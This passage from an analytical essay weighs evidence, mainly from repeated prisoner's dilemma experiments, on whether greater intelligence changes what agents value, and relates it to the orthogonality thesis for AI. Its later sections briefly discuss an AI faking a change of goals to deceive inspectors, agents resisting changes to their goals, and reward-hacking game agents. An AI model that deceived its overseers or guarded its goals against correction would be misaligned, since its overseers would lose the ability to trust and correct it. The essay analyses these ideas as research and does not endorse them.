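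However, their objection weakens any argument that moves from "intelligence is only a tool" to "a superintelligent AI would never question its goals". The second claim needs evidence about how particular systems reflect, which a definition of intelligence can't provide. Müller and Cannon still think that highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

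The Warwick data provide little evidence here, because doing well on a Raven test requires no reflection on what is worth wanting. If general intelligence led people to better goals through reflection, high scorers might have said more often than low scorers that they cooperated because it was right. They did not say so significantly more often, though the sample was small.

### Which goals would survive competition

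*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, considers which goals would last if many AI systems competed. The essay grants that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality. It disputes that an AI able to reflect and improve itself would probably stay attached to some trivial goal it happened to pick up in training.

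The argument is that keeping such a goal would put an AI at a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a concept that suits human purposes, and an AI whose understanding of physics kept changing would have to keep translating it into new terms. It would also have to keep treating paperclips as its ultimate aim after learning that the aim was an accident of training, and resist changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have these burdens, so over time they should win. They would value growing more intelligent and keeping their options open, and they might have no interest in human welfare.

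The hardest case for this argument, as lumpenspace admits, is an AI that gains control of everything before competition can weed it out. lumpenspace answers that keeping control would be very difficult and would continue to reward intelligence. That seems true, but an AI that wanted paperclips would also have a reason to become more intelligent, since this would help it keep control and make more paperclips. The argument therefore depends on how much of a burden translating the old goal would be, which the essay does not estimate.

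Critics on the forum replied that the orthogonality thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of minds could design. They said nobody had denied that competition makes some goals more likely than others. They also questioned whether a new understanding of the world usually changes what someone wants, since learning quantum mechanics overturns physics students' picture of matter but doesn't usually change their tastes in art. Another participant answered that losing one's belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal. Both examples are persuasive, and they suggest that whether a goal changes depends on whether it was based on the belief that changed.

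One reader doubted that competition favors intelligence at all. The reader argued that ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings so well, and that vast numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete a few very capable ones. The essay's author replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

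A comment on another online essay, *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, applies similar reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma. The commenter suggests that if the repeated game were an agent's entire environment, cooperation would be a "convergent value", meaning that all agents in that environment would come to hold it. Game theory does not support so definite a claim, because a population of agents that always defect is also stable.

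Even where competition favors cooperation, it acts on what agents do, not on their reasons. If a caring player and a selfish one both use the grim strategy, they earn the same against another grim player, so competition for points cannot favor either. Their scores can differ when they meet someone who cooperates unconditionally, because the selfish player will exploit that person for extra points and the caring player may not. Competition could therefore make cooperation common without making people or machines care about one another, and in a population with enough unconditional cooperators it would favor those who cared less.

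## The view that ability serves ends people already have

Proto and colleagues took the Warwick experiment to show that intelligence mostly affects how people think about what others do, learn from it and try to change it. They write that "intelligence modulates the response to incentives, rather than directly determining behavior." They did not conclude that able people have better values. They considered whether high scorers might be cooperative by inclination, or might get more satisfaction from winning approval and avoiding conflict, but decided that the data favored their explanation.

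On the given-ends reading, higher ability makes people better at pursuing ends they already have. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it could help a player think of better strategies. Always defecting is an obvious strategy, but it takes some invention to think of punishing a defection for three rounds and then waiting for three rounds of good conduct before cooperating again. Higher ability may also help a player carry out a strategy more reliably. Tit for tat requires a player to check the partner's last move every round, while always defecting requires no memory. The researchers doubted that students would differ much in inventing strategies for games this simple, and expected the main difference to be in carrying them out.

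### Defecting at a loss

Some of the best evidence for this reading is that low scorers gave up money. In the low-scoring rooms at δ = 0.75, about 43% of players always defected. Proto and colleagues estimated that this strategy would earn 30.0 points a round against the mix of strategies in those rooms, while cooperating with cooperators and punishing defectors would earn 36.8.

A player who cared only about money would therefore have earned more by cooperating conditionally, even in the low-scoring rooms. Greater selfishness alone cannot explain why so many low scorers defected in every round. Poor learning could, because a player who always defects never finds out how a partner would respond to steady cooperation. The mistake may have been understandable, since the players had less information than the researchers, who could see every game in the room.

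### A model of mistakes

Proto and colleagues use a formula to describe errors in carrying out a strategy. Suppose two players have just cooperated and one of them is considering defecting against a grim partner. At δ = 0.75, cooperation is worth 192 points in total and defection 125, as before. Over an average of four rounds, that comes to 48 and 31.25 points a round, so defecting loses the player 16.75 points a round. This loss is Δu, the difference in value, or utility, between the better action and the worse one.

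The chance that the player chooses the worse action is

1/(1 + exp(λ·Δu))

where λ (lambda) measures how precisely the player responds to differences in value. When λ is zero, the chance is one half, as if the player had tossed a coin. As λ grows, the chance falls toward zero. It also falls as Δu grows, because people are less likely to make expensive mistakes than cheap ones. The model assumes that λ rises with ability and that the utilities stay the same.

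Suppose two players value points equally, but one has λ = 0.1 and the other has λ = 0.2. For the first, λ·Δu is 1.675, and the chance of defecting by mistake is 1/(1 + 5.34), or about 16%. For the second, λ·Δu is 3.35 and the chance is about 3%. The gap widens when both partners have to avoid mistakes. After a round of mutual cooperation, a pair with λ = 0.1 would get through three more rounds without a mistake about 36% of the time, and a pair with λ = 0.2 about 81% of the time, so the second pair would get much more of what both pairs want.

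### Knowing a rule and not following it

Proto and colleagues explain these mistakes as goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule but still fails to act on it. In one test, people watch pairs of letters and numbers and read out any letter that appears on the right. A minus sign occasionally appears, which means they should switch to the left. People with lower intelligence scores more often ignore the sign, even though they understand what it means.

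Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, tested 88 people aged 19 to 65 on two tasks with five rules each. Participants started a task only once they could say correctly how to respond in every situation. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if someone responded correctly less than a quarter of the time when it applied, which happened in 28% of cases. In 65% of those cases, the person could still state the rule correctly at the end. How well people followed the rules correlated at 0.57 with their scores on a reasoning test similar to Raven's. Leaving out the rules that people had misremembered did not change the correlation.

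A player in a prisoner's dilemma might similarly intend to cooperate as long as the partner does, then defect on seeing that defecting earns 50 points and cooperating earns 48. This would be a failure to stick to a plan, and would be little evidence of how much the player cared for the partner.

The comparison is imperfect because Duncan and colleagues gave people the rules and checked that they knew them, while the Warwick players chose their own strategies and may have changed their minds. Neglect is also more common when instructions contain more rules, and "cooperate if we both just cooperated" is a very simple rule.

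### Who slipped, and in which games

Proto and colleagues counted a defection as an error if it came straight after both players had cooperated. Defecting then earns more against someone who cooperates unconditionally, but they estimated that fewer than a tenth of players did so. They defined errors similarly in the other games: choosing hare after both players had chosen stag, holding out after both had compromised, and breaking an established pattern of taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes.

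| Game | Points a round lost by the error | Share of choices that were errors | Change in log-odds of an error, lowest to highest Raven score (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 16.75 | 2.5% | −5.3 (1.0) |
| Battle of the Sexes with Compromise | 13.1 | 7.4% | −6.1 (1.7) |
| Battle of the Sexes | 16.1 | 1.9% | −3.3 (1.8) |
| Stag Hunt | 23 | 0.8% | −1.7 (3.3) |

All these figures are for δ = 0.75. A more negative number in the last column means high scorers made fewer errors relative to low scorers. The effect is large and clear in the prisoner's dilemma and the game with a compromise, where players can gain immediately by breaking the pattern. It is smaller and not statistically significant at the 5% level in the other two games.

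Slips after mutual cooperation were rare even among low scorers, but each one could end a profitable run and teach the partner to expect defection. The researchers think that small differences of this kind added up to the large gap in cooperation. Slips cannot directly account for the whole gap, since a player who always defects never reaches mutual cooperation and so cannot slip out of it.

After a partner defected, both high and low scorers nearly always defected in the next round, and high scorers did so slightly more often, if anything. Proto and colleagues suggest that high scorers' partners therefore learned sooner that defecting would leave them worse off.

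The timing of choices fits goal neglect less well. High scorers took longer to defect than to cooperate, while low scorers took about the same time for both. The researchers infer that cooperation had become routine for the high scorers and that defecting took thought. That is plausible, but a slow defection looks more like a decision than a lapse of attention. Many of these defections were probably replies to a partner's defection, so the times are weak evidence about lapses in particular.

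The table also conflicts with the formula. If ability simply raised λ, its effect on the log-odds of an error should be proportional to the points at stake, and so largest in the stag hunt, but it was smallest there. Proto and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not fit this version of the model and prefer a looser one, in which ability can have a different effect in each game. The looser version describes the errors better, but it has no term for utility, so its better fit is not evidence that people of different ability value the same things.

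The contrast between games is also less certain than it looks. The error rates imply only about 60 errors in the stag hunt and 45 in the Battle of the Sexes, and neither result on its own rules out an effect as large as the one in the prisoner's dilemma. In an analysis of all four games together, ability had a significantly weaker effect in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, but the difference between the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes was significant only at the looser 10% level.

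### Responding to other people's errors

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos take this explanation further in *Intelligence, Errors and Strategic Choices in the Repeated Prisoners Dilemma*. They note that economists have studied differences in trust and altruism extensively, and argue that attention and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) are also important. They again compared groups sorted by intelligence score with mixed groups. Cooperation and earnings were higher overall in the mixed groups. Low scorers consistently gained from mixing, while high scorers lost a smaller amount.

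High scorers also became less lenient when they played with low scorers. A lenient strategy overlooks some defections. Tit for two tats, for example, retaliates only after the partner has defected twice in a row. The researchers' explanation for the change is that low scorers make more errors, and that people choose stricter strategies when errors are common. Players chose less lenient strategies where error rates were higher, which is consistent with the researchers' model of how strategies spread through a population. This result was not obvious in advance, because a strict strategy such as grim turns a single slip into lasting defection.

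The more able players made fewer allowances for a partner who slipped. This fits poorly with the idea that able people cooperate because they are kinder, since a kind player might be expected to make more. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, reports that high scorers trust less able partners less when players know each other's scores, which fits the idea poorly too. But strictness doesn't prove selfishness, because someone who cared about a partner might also punish a defection in the hope of restoring cooperation.

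### From the results to the conclusion

The argument for the given-ends reading assumes that people of different ability want the same things from the game, and that they behave differently only where an immediate gain tempts them away from a longer-term plan. If both are true, ability seems to affect how well people form and carry out their plans, but not the goals of those plans.

On this reading, the Warwick finding is what a believer in the orthogonality thesis would expect. If people have the same goals, those who are more skilled at reaching them should get more of what they want. The high scorers earned more points, and their strategies would have suited a selfish player as well as a generous one.

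The premise about temptation supports the argument less than it appears to. In the stag hunt, a player who switches to hare immediately loses points, and so does the partner, so selfish and generous players would both stay with stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator immediately gains 2 points while the partner loses 36, so a generous player has an additional reason not to defect. If high scorers were more generous, they would therefore also cooperate more than others in games with a temptation and about as much as others in the stag hunt. The argument thus depends mainly on the premise that people of different ability have the same ends.

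### Whether the players had the same ends

That premise is partly built into the analysis. Before stating their hypotheses, Proto and colleagues assume that players, whatever their intelligence, try to reach a simple and efficient outcome with roughly equal earnings for both. They think their data support the assumption, and earlier experiments make it reasonable. But under this assumption, a low scorer's failure to reach such an outcome must be due to a lack of skill, because the possibility that the player did not want that outcome has been ruled out.

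The error formula has a similar history. It comes from a theory of choice under time pressure, which *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with someone choosing between square barcodes made of black and white cells. The chooser will receive a euro for every black cell in the barcode they pick. With no time to look, they pick at random or by whatever catches the eye. With unlimited time, they count the cells and pick the best barcode. In between, they make fewer mistakes the more time they have. Holding utility fixed makes sense here, because the same person wants euros just as much after ten seconds as after two. Proto and colleagues replace time with ability, so they have to assume that utility is the same across different people, which is a much bigger assumption.

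The formula cannot test this view, because utility and precision affect the result only through their product. Suppose a player with λ = 0.1 values each of the partner's points half as much as their own. If the player defects on a grim partner after mutual cooperation, the player loses 16.75 points a round and the partner loses 26.25, which the player counts as a total loss of 16.75 + 13.1, or about 29.9. The player makes this error about 5% of the time, compared with 16% for a wholly selfish player with the same λ. A wholly selfish player with λ = 0.18 would also make it about 5% of the time, so error rates alone cannot show whether a player is kinder or more precise.

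This is an instance of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a goal plus a planner that turns the goal into actions. They prove that any behavior is compatible with any goal, given a suitable planner. For example, a student who defects in every round may want points but plan badly. The student may instead want to finish ahead of the partner and plan well, since a player who always defects never ends up with fewer points than the partner. Or the student may want to lose points but plan badly.

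Nobody would believe the last of these, but neither the data nor a preference for the simplest explanation rules it out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reversing both the goal and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original. More rounds of play would not help, because their argument already supposes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer has to add assumptions about what people are like. Some are easy to accept, such as that students paid by the point want points. It is harder to assume that students with high and low scores care equally about their partners or about fairness.

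In the Battle of the Sexes, high scorers took turns more often, which divided the points more evenly. They may have been better at arranging an even division that everyone wanted, or they may have wanted one more, in which case ability went with a difference in ends. The evidence favors skill to some extent, because turns are hard to arrange without talking and both groups rarely broke the pattern once they had established it. Still, extra skill at earning points cannot be the whole explanation, because the high scorers did not earn significantly more.

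### The evidence from first moves and stated motives

Defenders of the given-ends reading can reply that the groups cooperated at similar rates in the first round and gave similar reasons for cooperating, and that a difference in values should have been visible in both. These results weakly support the view that the groups had the same ends.

Proto and colleagues estimate from 526 people that the odds of cooperating on the first move were 2.6 times as high for someone with the highest Raven score as for someone with the lowest. The p-value of 0.16 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 10. If the lowest scorer had an even chance of cooperating, the highest scorer's chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 91%. The corresponding estimate for agreeableness was 4.5, which the researchers treat as a real effect. That estimate is well inside the interval for ability,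 so the data do not rule out an effect of ability on first moves as large as that of agreeableness. First moves are also an imperfect measure of values, because a selfish player may open with cooperation at δ = 0.75 and a generous one may defect for fear of a bad partner.

The answers about motives are more direct evidence but come from fewer people. Even if the comparison included all 132 participants in the sessions where researchers asked these questions, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and could easily have missed a smaller one. People may also give the respectable answer regardless of their actual reasons.

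Proto and colleagues have somewhat better evidence on another possible difference in ends. High scorers might care more about doing well at any task they are given, which could raise both their test scores and their earnings. To check this, they gave some participants a tedious decoding task with no pay for correct answers and measured motivation by the number of items completed. Among 232 people, after adjusting for performance on this task, the highest Raven score was still associated with a cooperation rate about 36 percentage points above that of the lowest. General diligence is therefore an unlikely explanation for the link between ability and cooperation, but the task did not measure whether participants cared how many points a stranger earned.

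## The view that ability changes what people value

The Warwick experiment did not settle whether the high scorers cared more about their partners than the low scorers did. On the value-change reading, ability changes people's goals, for example by making them care more about others. The writers who come closest to defending this view rely more on history and child development than on games. They mostly accept that a brilliant agent with terrible goals could exist, but doubt that ability and good goals are easily separated.

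### Pinker on reason and violence

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over the centuries, partly because of better reasoning. He treats the choice between peace and attack as a prisoner's dilemma. Two peaceful neighbors get 5 points each. If one attacks the other, the aggressor gets 10 and the victim loses 100. If both attack, each loses 50. The numbers are arbitrary, but they reflect that victims usually lose far more than aggressors gain.

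Some of the causes Pinker describes work by changing what people get from attacking. Governments punish it, for instance, and trade makes peace more profitable. Neither requires anyone to have better values. But two other causes change how much people value the other side's payoff. One is sympathy, which grows when people mix with strangers or read novels that show them other people's minds. The other is the "escalator of reason", by which people come to see their own interests as no more important than anyone else's. In both cases, each side adds some of the other's payoff to its own:

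| Outcome | Your payoff | Your payoff plus the other side's |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 5 | 10 |
| You attack a peaceful neighbor | 10 | −90 |
| A neighbor attacks you and you stay peaceful | −100 | −90 |
| Both attack | −50 | −100 |

If people valued both payoffs equally, peace would be the better choice whatever the other side did. Pinker considers such equal concern unattainable but thinks smaller changes help, and the game's payoffs support the second point. Let α be the weight a player gives to the other side's payoff relative to their own. With a peaceful neighbor, peace is worth 5 + 5α and attack 10 − 100α, so the player keeps the peace if α exceeds 5/105, or about 0.05. With an attacker, staying peaceful is worth −100 + 10α and fighting back −50 − 50α, so the player fights back unless α exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83. Reasoning would therefore need to make people only slightly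 less selfish to stop them attacking peaceful neighbors, and they would still defend themselves.

Pinker cites two studies of dilemma games, the first of which is Jones's comparison of universities. In the second, about a thousand trainee truck drivers played a game once, and the second player saw the first player's move before choosing. Drivers who scored higher on intelligence tests were more likely to cooperate when they moved first. When they moved second, they were more likely to match the first player's move, whether it was cooperation or defection. Pinker concludes that intelligence promotes cooperation where people can foresee its benefits. This fits the given-ends reading at least as well, since foreseeing a benefit is a skill.

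Pinker also appeals to "superrationality", an idea from the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Two superrational players each expect the other to reason as they do and so make the same choice. They therefore cooperate even in a one-shot game, because each does better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players could reason this way and still be completely selfish. Pinker also uses the word for a viewpoint from which people count everyone's interests equally, and only this second sense involves a change in what people value.

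The historical evidence is broader but hard to interpret. Reasoned arguments against slavery, torture and despotism influenced reformers, and scores on tests of abstract reasoning rose through the twentieth century. But wealth, schooling and government changed too. *Swords into Syllogisms*, a critical review of Pinker's book in The New Atlantis, calls the claim that a smarter world is less violent perhaps the book's most disputable. Pinker credits stronger law enforcement with a roughly thirtyfold fall in European homicide, a fall that could have happened without any improvement in people's values.

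### Aaronson on education

In the 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people come to care mostly about heroin. But Aaronson thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far, and jokingly proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead of orthogonality. The name can be read literally in statistics, where the correlation between two traits is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that represent them. A right angle means no correlation, 80 degrees a correlation of 0.17, and 60 degrees a correlation of 0.5. Aaronson doesn't give a number, so the link could be anywhere from trivial to strong.

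Aaronson's main evidence is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, widening their empathy and helping to abolish slavery and emancipate women. He admits exceptions, such as A. Q. Khan, who learned to build nuclear weapons. A larger problem is that education isn't the same as skill at planning. Schools and books teach values directly, so educated people could have better values even if reasoning had no effect on what people value.

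Aaronson also calls the Second World War a civilization-scale test of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that the Allies won partly because their cause attracted more able scientists and thinkers. But many of those scientists were Jewish and had to flee the Nazis regardless of their moral insight. Aaronson dismisses most academics who supported the Nazis as second-rate, but it is hard to judge their ability fairly when one already knows which side they chose. Even if able people did prefer the better side, this would not show that ability had improved their values.

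### Railton's root connection

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) suggests that ability and good values might develop together. He proposes a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to the ethical features of a situation, such as who would suffer harm and whether someone intended it. If so, removing an agent's ethical sensitivity would seriously damage the rest of its intelligence.

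Railton starts with infants, who depend on other people and so need to predict them. They may begin by assuming that others think as they do, but they predict better once they represent other people's goals and beliefs separately from their own. Ethical judgment also requires knowing what others want and believe. Children who understand other minds better also get along better with their peers, even after researchers control for other abilities.

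Infants also have to trust people before they know whether those people are reliable, because they could never find out otherwise. Railton compares this to cooperating on the first move of a game. Toddlers will help a stranger finish a task without being promised a reward. By age three or four, children in a range of cultures resist adults' rules that they consider harmful or unfair.

This is good evidence that social and ethical understanding develop together, but weaker evidence that understanding people makes someone care about them. A con artist also needs an accurate picture of what other people want and believe. Railton describes an artificial system that would give "intrinsic weight" to other people's goals, but a system could predict people well without doing so.

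Railton uses research on psychopathy to argue that a lack of moral sensitivity impairs intelligence. Studies have found that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, including for themselves. These deficits make it hard for them to stick to long-term plans or relationships. But poor impulse control might cause both the bad planning and the bad conduct, in which case lack of concern for others need not have harmed their reasoning. One of the studies Railton cites examined adolescents in psychiatric hospitals, where researchers are unlikely to find callous people who manage their lives well.

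People with Machiavellian personalities are a harder case for Railton, who accepts that they can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return. A purely selfish recipient returns nothing. People who score high on Machiavellianism are more likely to play this "economically rational" way, but Railton knows of no human community in which most people do. He adds that the communities that work together most effectively depart furthest from this behavior.

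Railton concludes that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from being able to build one. Self-driving cars, for example, would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each used its data to gain an advantage over the others. This is a strong argument that a group benefits from cooperative members. But a selfish individual can benefit from such a group too, so the argument doesn't show that greater ability would make that individual less selfish.

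Railton also thinks artificial agents could be capable of "social-contract reasoning". An agent that can foresee the results of its actions, assess benefits and harms, make commitments and control its own behavior could negotiate rules that benefit everyone and then follow them. It would not need human emotions. Railton compares such agents to corporations and governments, which people already make agreements with even though their aims may differ. In *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, Kiener reports an objection that AI systems have no well-being and therefore no real interests to bargain over. Railton replied that events can still advance a system's objectives, which is enough to give it interests. That seems right for bargaining, but it also means a party can join a social contract entirely for its own ends.

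### Reflection on conflicting or mistaken aims

None of these arguments explains exactly how better reasoning would change what someone wants. It might expose aims that conflict or have no basis. Pinker notes that people gave up witch hunts when the beliefs behind them collapsed. But this need not have changed any final goal, since someone who hunted witches to protect children presumably still wanted the children to be safe. Reflection is more likely to change final goals when they conflict. Bostrom allows that people may want to change some of their final goals to make them more consistent, and Müller and Cannon point out that people often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another and they have to decide which matters more.

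Ability can change an agent's values only if the agent has several final goals, or at least wants its goals to make sense, and acts on its conclusions. To become kinder, the agent probably also needs some initial concern for others. Even then, someone who cares about friends but not strangers could become consistent by caring either more about strangers or less about friends.

Pinker expects concern to widen because people have to justify their values to one another. "My tribe comes first" persuades nobody outside the tribe, while people who value their own interests could all agree to a rule that protects everyone. This is plausible when people need each other's agreement. But someone can accept such a rule for selfish reasons. I can also think, without contradiction, that my pain is bad for me and yours is bad for you, and care only about mine.

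### Habits that become values

Someone might start cooperating because it benefits them, continue out of habit, and eventually value it for its own sake. Ability could speed this up, because able people find beneficial ways to cooperate sooner and so get more practice. Pinker thinks that people who avoid violence for fear of punishment get used to restraint and keep it up when nobody is watching. Trade may similarly teach people to consider their customers' interests. But Pinker knew of no experiment on whether people treat each other less cruelly after a profitable exchange. Railton cites research suggesting that people normally give weight to others' interests when dealing with them, and that doing so can reinforce itself.

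Bostrom gives an everyday example of a final goal that changes with circumstances. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

This route works only if what an agent repeatedly does can change what it wants. An agent that calculates the best action from a fixed goal each time could keep cooperating without coming to value cooperation. The agent must also let its goals change. Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to resist this, much as Gandhi, in Yudkowsky's example, would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. People often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are.

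The Warwick participants' answers about their motives showed no sign of such a change, but a session of about 45 minutes is a poor test of a change that might take years. The same process could also make people worse. Where people gain by cheating, the more able would learn to cheat sooner than others, and might come to value ruthlessness for its own sake.

### Choosing to become trustworthy

An agent can also change its final goals deliberately, like Bostrom's agent that makes keeping its commitments a final goal. Whether this is better than pretending to change them depends on how well others can inspect its goals. Suppose the agent plays the Warwick game once with a partner that always keeps deals, but agrees to cooperate only if an inspection shows that the agent will too. The inspection is right with probability q. Without a deal, both defect and get 25 points each.

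Suppose an inspection of an agent's goals is right with probability q. An agent that has really changed its goals earns 48 points when the inspection is right and 25 when it is wrong, so it can expect 25 + 23q. An agent that only pretends earns 25 when the inspection is right. When the inspection is wrong, it makes a deal and earns 50 by cheating, so it can expect 50 − 25q. A real change is better when q exceeds 25/48, or about 52%. The inspection needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss because cheating earns just 2 points more than mutual cooperation. If mutual cooperation were worth 32 points instead of 48, the inspection would have to be right more than 78% of the time.

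The agent must therefore be able to change its goals, others must be able to verify the change, and the agent must not be able to reverse it secretly. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an agent's desire to make such a change would probably depend on its intelligence, and that many kinds of agents might adopt similar goals for this reason. But a more intelligent agent might also be better at deceiving inspectors, so any link between ability and trustworthiness would depend on whether inspectors could still detect the deception. The new goal would also be narrow, since an agent that values keeping its word need not care about people it has promised nothing.

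Bostrom lists other reasons for an agent to change its final goals. It may have a final goal of becoming compassionate, or it may want to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about its goals. It may also delete part of its goals to save memory or processing if that part will rarely make a difference. Concern for people it never expects to meet could be one of the first parts it deletes. So even when greater ability leads an agent to change its goals, the new goals may be worse.

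### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung (2024) replies to Railton and to Müller and Cannon that moral understanding does not entail moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider its goal, but would usually have no motive to change it, because changing it would result in fewer paperclips.

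This is a good answer to Railton's argument, because an agent could learn to recognize harm without wanting to prevent it. It is also a good answer to the idea that reflection would lead a single-minded agent to better goals. It is less effective against the idea that habits become values, because a habit can change what someone wants even if they have no reason to change it. It also doesn't rule out an agent choosing to become trustworthy, and Dung accepts that, in exceptional cases, changing a final goal serves the agent's current goals.

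Dung also considers an argument from two views in moral philosophy. Moral realists hold that there are objective moral truths, and moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward realism, and about 41% toward internalism. If both views are true and people can know moral truths, it seems that a superintelligence would know what is right and have some motivation to do it.

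Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist would conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that would not make the machine any less dangerous.

A more difficult objection is that people do revise their final goals. Dung first suggests that people's final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This is unconvincing, since people on hunger strike refuse food for something they value more, and a parent's love for a child is hard to reduce to such a drive.

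Dung's other answer is that intelligence and final goals may be independent in AI but linked in humans, because AI systems and humans acquire their goals differently. This answer is better, but it requires a larger concession. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward and train a system to get as much of it as possible. They can use almost any reward, and the system may become very good at something pointless. For example, some game-playing systems have learned to go in circles collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks with almost any reward.

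*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a possible reason for the difference, although it presents the idea as an objection to orthogonality. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together because both help an organism survive and grow, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. A machine that did not evolve might lack this connection. Even in animals, the connection doesn't guarantee kindness, since a predator's knowledge also serves its survival.

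### A link that exists only in humans

Ability might improve people's goals only because of something peculiar to humans, such as a long childhood spent depending on others. If so, Bostrom's claim about possible minds would still be true, since other minds could lack that feature, but the link would matter to anyone who trains AI on human behavior. Bostrom suggests that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit its motives and keep some of them as it became more intelligent, if the copying and later changes did not corrupt them.

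Language models learn from what people write. If able writers tend to be more considerate, a model that learns to reason like them may also learn to behave considerately, even if it lacks whatever causes the link in people. But this link might not last as the model becomes more capable. Human writing contains no examples of how a mind far more able than any person behaves. Developers usually also train language models with reinforcement learning, which could reward behavior that considerate people would avoid.

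Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, note that more capable AI systems tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and point out that capable models without such training don't show the same agreement. In nine studies with 3,895 participants in total, they found that people tend to infer from an AI's intelligence that it is moral and wants to act morally. That inference might be roughly right for current systems, but it would fail if developers stopped the safety training.

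Why able people cooperate also affects what a model could learn from them. If ability has made them care more about others, a model might learn to care from their example, or at least to act as though it did. If they cooperate because their partners can retaliate, a model that learned the pattern accurately would stop cooperating with partners who can't. Records of long repeated games could look the same in both cases, so developers would also need examples of able people giving something up to help others when they had nothing to gain later.

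## What able people do when cooperation does not pay

The given-ends reading and the value-change reading both predict that able people will cooperate more in a long repeated game. Their predictions differ when cooperation does not pay, as in an anonymous one-shot game or when someone gives money to a stranger.

| Situation | Given-ends reading | Value-change reading |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game with a high chance of another round | Able people cooperate more, because it earns them more | Able people cooperate more, partly because they care more |
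| Anonymous one-shot game | Able people cooperate no more than others, and less if others cooperate by mistake | Able people cooperate more |
| Giving to a stranger who cannot respond | Able people give no more than others | Able people give more |

On the given-ends reading, ability does not change how much people want to help strangers, so able people need not be selfish. An able person who wants to help strangers will be good at it. Able people who cooperate in a one-shot game are therefore evidence against the reading only if they cooperate more often than others. The Warwick sessions at δ = 0.5 could not test whether they do, because cooperation could still pay there.

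### What one-shot cooperation reveals

Suppose two people play the Warwick game once, and let α again be the weight a player gives to one of the partner's points relative to one of their own. If the partner is sure to cooperate, cooperating is worth 48 + 48α to the player and defecting is worth 50 + 12α. The player cooperates when

48 + 48α ≥ 50 + 12α, or α ≥ 2/36 ≈ 0.06

If the partner is sure to defect, cooperating is worth 12 + 50α and defecting 25 + 25α, so the player cooperates when

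12 + 50α ≥ 25 + 25α, or α ≥ 13/25 = 0.52

A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points so that the partner gains 36, which takes hardly any goodwill. If the partner defects, cooperating means giving up 13 points so that the partner gains 25, and the player has to value the partner's points more than half as much as their own to do it.

If a player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperating lowers the player's own score by 13 − 11p points on average and raises the partner's by 25 + 11p. The player therefore cooperates when α, the weight placed on the partner's points, is at least (13 − 11p)/(25 + 11p). This threshold is about 0.46 at p = 0.1, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. A player with an α of 0.1 who expects cooperation may therefore cooperate, while a player with an α of 0.4 who expects defection defects. To learn about people's ends from one-shot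 choices, researchers have to ask players what they expect, or let one player see the other's move before choosing.

### One-shot games in the laboratory

In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) tested 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics. Each played once, alone in a room, against someone they never met. Both players earned 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 points and the cooperator earned none. Afterwards the players took a reasoning test similar to Raven's.

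Of the 38 players who scored at or below the median, 53% cooperated, compared with 37% of the 30 who scored above it. With groups this small, that gap could easily arise by chance. The study's main analysis, which uses exact scores, gives a clearer result: 15 more IQ points nearly halved the odds of cooperating. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, running from a reduction of about 72% to one of about 4%. Higher scores were strongly associated with defection within the lower half, but there was no clear relation within the upper half.

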